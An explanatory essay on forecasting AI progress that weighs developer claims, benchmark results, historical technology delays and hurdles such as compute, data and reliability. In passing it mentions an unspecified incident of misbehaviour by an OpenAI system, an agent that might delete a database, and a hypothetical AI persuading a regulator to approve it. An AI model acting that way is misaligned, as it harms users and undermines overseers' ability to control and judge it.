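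The amount of code is even harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* gives the prospectus's third-quarter figure as more than 45 times. Part of that jump could come from a change of measure, from the typical engineer to the average. A few people running large numbers of agents would raise the average a lot without changing the typical engineer's output.

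Useful work has grown much less than the amount of code. METR (2026) calculated in July that Anthropic's researchers had an uplift of between about 2.3 and 2.9 under several sets of assumptions. The true figure would be lower if AI writes wordier code than people do, or writes a lot of code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing. In 2025 Redwood Research guessed that the uplift would be below 2 even if AI really wrote 90% of the code.

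If AI writes 90% of the code, people also still have plenty to do, as Amodei said when he made the forecast. Programmers would have to decide what the software was for, how to design it and whether it was secure. He later complained that people thought the forecast had failed because Anthropic had not dismissed 90% of its engineers. He was right that this did not disprove it. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while AI took over most of the coding.

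*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents produced. Losing an engineer whose attention limits what the agents can do would greatly reduce what they get done, so AI's share of the code could reach 99% some time before the Automated Coder arrives.

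### When the evidence for a claim misleads

Developers often back their claims with benchmark scores, which can be accurate and still mislead. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved under 2%. Epoch AI did not disclose until after the announcement that OpenAI had paid for the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of them, with solutions, though it had agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released, which scored about 10%. The gap does not prove that anyone cheated, because OpenAI may have tested a stronger version or used more computing power. Still, outsiders should have given the first score less weight than a result from a test the developer had never seen.

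In April 2025, Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick as second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version specially tuned for conversation. When the version that the public could download was ranked later, it came 32nd. Voters had preferred the experimental model, but customers who chose Llama 4 because of that ranking got a different one.

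OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored differently on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the software around the model. The test consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available during a long task.

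The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals. The higher score, 99.9%, may better indicate what OpenAI can do in-house, because a company automating its own engineering would use every tool it had. Comparing that score with an older model's score on the standard set-up would make a change of software look like a large improvement in the model's ability.

Sarma and colleagues want permanent testing that is independent of the AI companies and uses questions the developers never see. They note that leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years. Until such testing exists, it makes sense to set *b* higher for a claim that rests on a test the developer chose.

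### The research intern and the researcher

OpenAI has promised an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its record on the research intern is the best available guide to how it will judge whether it has kept that promise. Altman announced both goals in October 2025 but gave no test for either. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had achieved the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

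The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so an agent that completed only one in ten three-day tasks might satisfy it. Human interns need help too, so the frequent interventions on four-to-eight-hour tasks don't refute the claim, but they show how little independence an agent needs to be called an "intern". OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

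OpenAI also reported that agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* noted that the declaration came a day after OpenAI acknowledged another incident of misbehaviour by its AI. OpenAI may have chosen the timing because it wanted better news, but it also had a September deadline to meet.

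OpenAI's wording about 2028 is modest. Altman called the researcher an internal goal that OpenAI might completely fail to reach, and the company now says it is making "strong progress". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability of 60% or more that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The system he describes is more independent than OpenAI's, and his deadline is nine months later.

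OpenAI describes the researcher as working "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. That description could also fit a system whose code human engineers still repair, which would not be an Automated Coder. Under a stricter criterion, outside auditors could randomly pick 50 of the company's research projects that would each take a skilled researcher at least a month. The AI would plan the experiments, write all the code and report the results, while people would only approve each stage. The goal would be met if OpenAI's own researchers accepted the results of at least half the projects by 31 March 2028.

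OpenAI can see unreleased models and its agents' results on real research, so it knows things that no outside forecaster does. Some of what it has published points to a large remaining gap. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its researchers' agents produce, and people still choose which ideas to pursue. An ambitious date helps the company attract staff and investment, but some of its statements don't serve that interest. On the same weekend as the declaration, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Someone who only wanted to impress investors would have had little reason to ask for rules that could delay the product.

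For the last step, suppose a forecaster starts at 40%, another invented number. OpenAI would probably have set a goal like this whether or not it was going to succeed, so let *a* be 90% and *b* 75%. The promise then raises the probability from 40% to 44%. If auditors instead confirmed that AI was already completing month-long projects at OpenAI, and *a* was still 90% but *b* only 20%, the probability would rise from 40% to 75%.

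The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but OpenAI's target has no such condition. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough, and it paused some training last summer. Anthropic has gone further. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) describes an amended prospectus in which the company says it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. A forecaster who uses one of the project's conditional probabilities as a starting figure should therefore lower it before applying the promise. The forecaster should also decide now how to score a deliberate pause that runs past March 2028. For grading the date, it should count as a failure, with a note of the reason.

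## Learning from technologies that arrived later than promised

OpenAI says it has met one research goal so far, but a single result is weak evidence about whether it will meet the next. Other technologies offer forecasters a longer record of how often people who promised a technology by some date were right, and how late it came when they were wrong.

### Building a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate, the share of those cases that turned out a certain way. If 12 out of 40 comparable promises came true on time, the base rate is 30%. A forecaster can start from that figure and adjust it for how AI differs from the past cases. The existence of a promise is not itself a reason to adjust the figure, because all 40 cases began with one.

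The forecaster should write down a rule for which technologies to include before checking how they turned out. The rule could cover every technology for which a government or a leading company published a target date between 1950 and 2010. Without a rule, people tend to think of examples that match their view of AI, such as flying cars if they doubt it or the internet if they believe in it. Miikkulainen and colleagues based their four phases on computing and the web, which had both already succeeded, so their comparison could not show how often a promising technology stalls.

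Each entry in a record of past technology promises needs to show when the promise was made, when the technology was due, when it arrived and what caused any delay. Dividing the actual wait by the promised wait gives a delay ratio, which makes a ten-year promise comparable with a two-year one. A ratio of 1 means the technology arrived on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as promised.

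| Promise | Made | Due | Happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion (Herbert Simon) | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 4 |
| 65,000 components on a chip (Gordon Moore) | 1965 | 1975 | About 1975 | 1 |
| A crewed moon landing (John F. Kennedy) | 1961 | 1969 | 1969 | 1 |
| The human genome sequence (US government) | 1990 | 2005 | 2003 | 0.9 |
| Self-driving cars that ordinary people can use (Google) | 2012 | 2017 | 2020, in part of Phoenix | 1.6 |
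| A new reactor at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia | 2012 | 2016 | 2023 | 2.8 |

Six cases are too few to establish a base rate, and these are famous partly because of how they ended. They do show that large projects sometimes finish on time. In both the moon landing and the genome project, a government funded the work until it was done, and everyone could tell when it was finished.

Promises that nobody has kept yet are harder to handle. Ford said in 2016 that it would have driverless taxis in service by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding the company that was developing them. That promise has no delay ratio because the taxis never arrived, but leaving it out would make the typical delay look shorter than it is. The forecaster can instead rank all the cases by delay, with Ford's at the late end, and use the median.

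People can also disagree about which class AI belongs to. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about whether AI will transform society come mostly from different views of technological history, and much less from technical facts. Their example is the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off. He thinks each is followed by another that grows faster still, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Comparing AI with single technologies will therefore suggest a slower future than comparing it with whole sequences of them.

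Long sequences can also mislead forecasters. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Technology changed enormously, but its progress did not become infinite. Forecasters can at most try several reference classes and report how much the resulting forecasts differ.

### Earlier AI

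AI has also taken longer to develop than some researchers predicted. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, traced many old predictions to their original sources and concluded that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but confined to some researchers. Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any human around 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

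Some of the best-known quotations make the optimism look more extreme than it was. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers accused the reporter of inventing quotations.

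A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what the field believed. Only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. The second group, whom journalists did not quote, has turned out to be right.

The main obstacle was that programs that worked on small problems failed on larger ones. A program that chooses among 10 options at each step has to consider 100,000 sequences of five steps, but 10 billion sequences of ten steps. Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it growing explosively. He recalled that when he joined a few years later, researchers had found that the new methods didn't seem to work on more complicated problems.

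Governments had begun to lose patience by then. In 1966 ALPAC, a US advisory committee, reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 James Lighthill's report gave the British government grounds to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in a 1969 book that simple neural networks had serious limits, and funding for research on them dwindled to almost nothing. Neural networks are the basis of today's AI, so the loss of funding may have delayed it, though nobody can say by how much. Computers at the time were far too slow to train anything like a modern network anyway.

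Historians disagree about whether AI as a whole collapsed in the 1970s. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field at the time, thought promising applications had kept total funding up, and called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

The AI boom of the 1980s was in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it about $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But the programs could not learn, and outside very specialised tasks they rarely did better than human experts. They were also expensive to keep up to date, and by the end of the decade investors had left.

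Muehlhauser thinks this second boom was mainly about useful products. He knew of only three published predictions of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Since hardly anyone promised human-level AI, expert systems fit better among commercial products that disappointed their buyers than among failed promises of human-level AI.

Senior AI scientists saw that collapse coming. At a conference in 1984, close to the peak, they introduced the term "AI winter" to warn that excessive expectations could end in disaster. Sarma and colleagues put the largest project of the expert-systems era at roughly $500 million over a decade, and the big technology companies now spend several hundred times that amount every year. This spending makes it harder to dismiss the present boom as a repeat, but it also means that a loss of confidence would remove far more funding.

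### Factory electrification

Electric power worked long before it made factories much more productive. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920. Factory productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and the economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, attributed roughly half of that acceleration to the growth in electric motors. The lag was about forty years counting from Edison's station, or about twenty counting from when factories began to adopt motors in large numbers.

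The delay came from factory buildings designed around steam power. One large engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so every machine had to stand near a shaft. At first, many owners only replaced the engine with a big electric motor, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the others.

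This meant building a new factory, and an owner whose old factory still made money had good reason to wait. Economists call such spending complementary investment, because the new technology is worth much less without it. It can make productivity look worse for a while, since a company pays for the reorganisation before it benefits. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, whose work Sarma and colleagues cite, call this dip and the later recovery the productivity J-curve.

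A technology's economic effects can arrive late even when its developers keep their promises. In 1880, a forecaster could have been right that electric motors would soon work and still have expected their effect on the economy forty years too early.

### Nuclear power

Scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor four years later. A Soviet plant was supplying electricity to the public by 1954. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had just over 100 by then.

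Cost was the biggest problem. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (US Congressional Budget Office, 2008) compared the estimated and actual costs of 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. Before interest, they cost on average about three times what their builders had expected. Utilities often started building before they finished the design. Regulators also tightened safety rules during construction, so builders had to redo completed work. Delay was also expensive because of interest. A dollar borrowed at 10% grows to $1.61 in five years and $2.59 in ten.

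The American market for new reactors had already collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though many people blame the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The accident led to more rules and raised the cost of reactors still under construction.

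France had the same technology, but in 1974 its government decided to build reactors rapidly, using a few standard designs and one state-owned utility. By 1990 they supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity, so physics does not explain the American delay. People still disagree about how much of it to blame on regulation and how much on poor management. The two new reactors at Vogtle cost more than $30 billion, against an estimate of about $14 billion, which suggests that the problem has lasted.

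American nuclear reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them, whereas the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest of these cases to present AI. In 2004 no vehicle finished a 142-mile desert race that the US military organised for driverless cars. Five vehicles finished a similar race the next year, and Google started developing self-driving cars in 2009. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise it.

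Early progress on self-driving cars was misleading because most driving is easy. A car that can handle 99% of situations may do well in a demonstration, but it can't be used as a taxi. The remaining situations are of many kinds, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each is so rare that engineers cannot collect many examples of it.

Proving that a self-driving car is safe takes longer than making it safe. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If *r* is the death rate per mile, the chance that a car with that rate will drive *n* miles without a death is *e*^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *r*, or 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover this distance. A major change to the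 software could require repeating the test.

A single accident can also end a company's business. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and a year later General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

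Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did succeed. It opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Even at ten miles a ride, that would be less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* describes self-driving cars as "nowhere near ubiquitous".

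### Causes that delay invention and causes that delay diffusion

The same few causes explain most of these delays. Some delayed the invention of a technology, and others delayed its diffusion, meaning its spread once it worked.

| Cause of delay | Clearest example | What it delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that fail on larger problems | AI in the 1960s | Invention |
| Loss of funding | Neural networks after 1969 | Invention |
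| Unreliability in rare situations | Self-driving cars | A usable product |
| Complementary investment | Factory electrification | Diffusion |
| Rising cost | American nuclear power | Diffusion |
| Regulation | Nuclear power, self-driving cars | Diffusion |

The causes of delays in diffusion are easier to see in advance than the causes of delays in research. In 1900 an engineer could count the factories that still ran on shafts and belts. In 1960 it was much harder to know that the available AI methods would fail on larger problems, although a few people argued that they would. Muehlhauser was surprised to find that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research had been largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had hardly responded to it.

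### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades. They present this as a median outcome, not a certainty.

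They divide the path into four steps, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. In adoption, people and companies decide to use the products. Diffusion, in their narrower sense, is the change in organisations, laws and norms that lets the products have their full effect. These steps resemble RAND's three stages, but the argument here is that each step has its own speed limit.

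Innovation is slow where mistakes cause harm. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because a lost game harms nobody. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but their makers could expand each round of practice only as far as safety allowed, so the process took more than two decades. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. If so, slow adoption will also slow product development.

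Adoption is slow because people take time to change their habits. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Usage rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

Institutions change more slowly and less predictably. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although its drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals did adopt a newer system to detect sepsis, but it missed two thirds of the cases.

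Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI hitting a technical limit. They say neither disappointing models nor breakthroughs should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They think even AI that improves its own design would not get past the speed limits, because those limits lie outside the AI. When asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025.

### The case for faster diffusion

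The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that the two looked only at the most cautious. Hospitals took years to approve a sepsis tool, but a study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospital. A general-purpose chatbot requires little installation because people can consult it much as they would a colleague. In another survey, the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

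In the project's forecast, the users who matter most are AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. If they automate their own research, the resulting AI could help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape or designing robots and factories.

The project also disputes the lesson from self-driving cars. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't inherently require decades of practice. Self-driving cars took decades because their software learned inefficiently, and future AI may learn more efficiently.

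An AI that learned quickly would shorten the time needed to make a self-driving car safe, but the company would still have to prove that it was safe. An examiner can license a teenager after a short test because people have a century of experience with human drivers, but they have no such experience with a new kind of driver, however quickly it learned.

The idea that AI could install itself is also hard to use in a forecast. It may well be true of an AI far more capable than any person, but it doesn't help us estimate how long the world will take to adopt the systems that come before it. And some obstacles exist because people want them. A safety regulator might become more cautious if an AI argued very persuasively for its own approval.

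*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on an internet forum, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not mean AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because the first years of a slow technology and of an accelerating one can look the same. Current figures can show whether either side is already wrong, but they cannot settle what much more capable AI will do.

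### What the adoption figures show

AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology, measured by the number of people who have tried it. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, and telephones took about six, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Epoch AI also finds that newer technologies have generally spread faster than older ones, so AI's rapid spread continues an existing trend.

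Much of this speed comes from earlier investment. An electrified house needed wires and a power station, while a chatbot runs on a phone its user already owns. The comparison shows how quickly people will try something cheap and easy, but not how quickly a company will reorganise around it.

Measures of heavier use are much lower.

| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Organizations that have adopted AI (Stanford HAI) | 88% |
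| People who have adopted generative AI within three years (Stanford HAI) | Nearly 53% |
| Workers worldwide who use generative AI daily (PwC survey, in Business Standard) | 14% |
| Workers worldwide who use AI agents daily (the same survey) | 6% |
| US work hours that involved generative AI in August 2024 (Narayanan) | 0.5% to 3.5% |

The last row comes from a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. The study estimated that AI raised labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%, which matches a 25% gain in each hour in which people used it. The figure is two years old and is probably higher now. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a president's adviser could settle a tariff policy in one session with a chatbot.

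One survey suggests that three quarters of doctors consult ChatGPT about patients, but in another, by the publisher Elsevier and cited in Business Standard, use for any particular clinical activity was still quite low. Both can be true if many doctors ask for occasional advice but few have changed how they work.

AI has raised productivity on some tasks, but the gains are uneven. Stanford HAI cites studies in which AI raised marketing output by 50% and productivity by 26% in software development and about 15% in customer support, with smaller gains where the work needs deeper reasoning. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed they had been 20% faster. Research in Denmark found almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024, which is consistent with either a slow technology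 or the early part of a J-curve.

Observers in late 2026 mostly describe shallow use of AI. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the revolution could take a century. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) compared the spread of AI with decades of sociological research on how people take up new tools. In that research, early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until the benefits are obvious. By that standard, the article finds AI adoption "totally normal".

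The figures so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for the economy as a whole, and the AI Futures Project's forecast for AI companies. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its code written by AI rose from almost none to more than 90% in under two years. No hospital or bank has reported anything similar. Both forecasts for 2027 could come true if AI automates research inside a few companies while life outside them stays much as it was in 2025.

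### When experts were too pessimistic

A fair reference class also includes technologies that came sooner than experts expected. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, warned in 1963 that forecasters tend to extend past trends in a straight line, and so keep "predicting faster railroad trains" and miss the aeroplane.

Wilbur Wright, co-inventor of the aeroplane, made a similar mistake. He told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Enrico Fermi had a nuclear reactor running nine years later. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer would need about ten years to beat a top professional without a head start. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo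 did it in March 2016.

These examples were selected, just as the famous failures were, so they can't show how often experts are too pessimistic. All three also concern the date of an invention rather than its widespread use. Flight took decades to become ordinary transport, and reactors took more than ten years to supply electricity to the public. AlphaGo had its effect at once because it only had to win a match. Experts have misjudged the dates of inventions by decades in both directions, but it is hard to find a major technology that changed the whole economy sooner than its promoters expected.

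### Which delays could affect the Automated Coder

The Automated Coder stage depends mostly on invention, because one company has to build the system and rely on it, and no one else has to adopt it. The decades that factories took to electrify are therefore a poor guide to when this stage will arrive, though a better one to how soon other companies could do without their software engineers. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. A forecaster should check whether such a claim is about one AI company or the whole profession before comparing it with the AI Futures Project's dates.

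Unreliability in rare situations could still delay this stage. Programmers can test most code automatically and undo most mistakes, so practice is cheaper and safer than it is for cars. But an agent that occasionally deletes a database or introduces a security hole needs someone to watch it, much as Tesla's taxis did. A company that depended on its engineers to do this would not choose to lose them. Some complementary investment is necessary too. Anthropic's staff already cannot read everything their agents produce, and the company may have to reorganise how it reviews work before more capable agents make much difference.

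Delay ratios, the actual wait divided by the promised one, give a rough range of dates for OpenAI's automated researcher. In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having one by March 2028, 29 months later. At the genome project's ratio of 0.9, it would arrive around the end of 2027. At the 1.6 of Google's cars, it would arrive in August 2029, and at the 4 of Simon's chess computer, in the middle of 2035. The best reason to give 2035 a low probability is that today's agents already do much of a researcher's work, while in 1957, when Simon made his prediction, no program played chess near a champion's level. That doesn't rule 2035 out, because some of the difficulties that delayed the chess computer became visible only after years of good progress.

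## Listing the hurdles that could slow AI now

No one can list the difficulties AI developers haven't encountered yet, but some current ones can already be measured. A hurdle belongs in a forecast only if the forecaster can say how it would slow progress and what an observer would see if it did.

### Chips, memory, electricity and money

The world's stock of AI chips is growing by about 3.3 times a year, more slowly than the computation used to train leading models, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Training can outgrow the stock only while companies give it a growing share of their chips. They have some room to do this, because in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing on final training runs and the rest on experiments. But chips moved from experiments to training no longer help researchers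 find better methods. Figures on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so a slowdown could begin without outsiders noticing.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of computing power, partly because finding better algorithms also takes computing power. On their assumption, if training compute began to double every year instead of every six months, a four-month doubling time for horizons would become eight months. The Automated Coder date from the earlier calculation would then move from June 2029 to the summer of 2032.

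Every advanced AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers to supply larger customers instead. AI companies can usually outbid the makers of phones and laptops, so a memory shortage is likely to raise the price of consumer goods well before it limits training.

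Electricity may be harder to buy quickly. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to plug them into. Local opposition adds to the problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that objectors stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that companies had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. Some of those projects will have moved elsewhere, so the figure overstates the lost capacity.

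The money comes mostly from investors and from the profits of large technology companies, because AI developers' own revenue does not yet cover their spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At that growth rate, they would spend about $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $12.6 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of the world's current annual output. The growth therefore has to slow at some point, probably around the end of the decade, and it could slow sooner if investors lost confidence.

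| Supply | Sign that it is slowing AI | Sign that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The world's AI computing capacity takes a year or more to double | Capacity keeps doubling about every seven months |
| Memory | Chipmakers have finished processors waiting for memory | Memory prices fall while sales of AI chips rise |
| Electricity | Companies store chips they cannot power | New data centres open on time and run near full load |
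| Money | A leading developer fails to raise funds or cuts its plans | A developer's revenue pays for its next model |

The Decoder reported that Anthropic thinks limits on energy or chips are unlikely to stall AI progress, because no flattening is visible so far. This is weak evidence, since an S-curve could also show no flattening at this stage. Power stations and memory factories take years to build, so orders for them would give an earlier warning of a stall.

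### Training data

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program or another model scores its attempts. They now need more tasks whose results can be checked.

Researchers disagree about how serious a shortage of training data would be. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms has been progress in data. Filtering bad text out of the training set probably helps only once, but practice tasks are easier to produce in quantity, and AI may be able to help design them. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anson Ho and colleagues, who argue that most improvements in algorithms let a model learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms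 would partly make up for a shortage. The most direct evidence would be how much AI companies spend on data, but almost nobody outside the companies knows this.

If data is the limit, AI should keep improving where answers are easy to check and stall where they are not. A shortage of data is fairly unlikely to slow progress toward the Automated Coder, because a program can test whether code works. It is more likely to slow progress on writing code that will still be easy to change in two years, because checking that takes two years.

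### Reliability on long tasks

Anthropic found that Claude's success rate in real-world use falls as tasks get longer, much as it does in METR's tests. One simple explanation is that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Under that assumption, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* has a 2^(−*t*/*h*) chance of finishing a task of length *t*. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

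METR's figures don't fit this explanation well. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. If its risk of failure were constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The model failed more of the short tasks than it would have with a constant risk. The most likely reason is that it couldn't do some tasks, whatever their length. If so, developers have to find and fix many particular weaknesses, and making models better at sustaining long tasks would help less.

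In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. A success rate above 90% would be good evidence that AI had become reliable enough for a day's work. If the rate were still below 50% a year from now while benchmark scores kept rising, unreliability would be the main reason engineers still had jobs.

### Whether present methods are enough

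Yann LeCun, who shared computing's 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) shows that he still held this view in September. His best-known argument is that errors accumulate as a language model writes an answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of leading the answer irreversibly astray, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and under 1% for 5,000.

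The weak point is the word "irreversibly", because current models check their work, run their code and go back to correct mistakes. They regularly produce working programs far longer than 5,000 tokens. This does not answer LeCun's other argument, that a system trained mainly on text learns too little about the physical world to plan in it. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds the kind of systems he recommends, so his forecast deserves the same scrutiny as those of other developers.

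Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. He wants to combine neural networks with software that follows explicit rules. He published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the measured trends have continued since.

The best evidence for those who expect scaling to continue is how regular it has been. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, and the relationship has stayed close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude. ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on Marcus' objection, since its puzzles are new to the model. With the standard set-up, the best score rose from below 1% when the test came out in March 2026 to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%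 in September.

Marcus could reply that Astra did much better still with OpenAI's software around it, a combination that looks a little like the hybrid he recommends. A capability index also covers only abilities that someone has managed to test. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might become very good at improving benchmark scores but remain poor at making the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in a new environment. They add that a narrow system might make such a breakthrough by accident while trying to improve a score.

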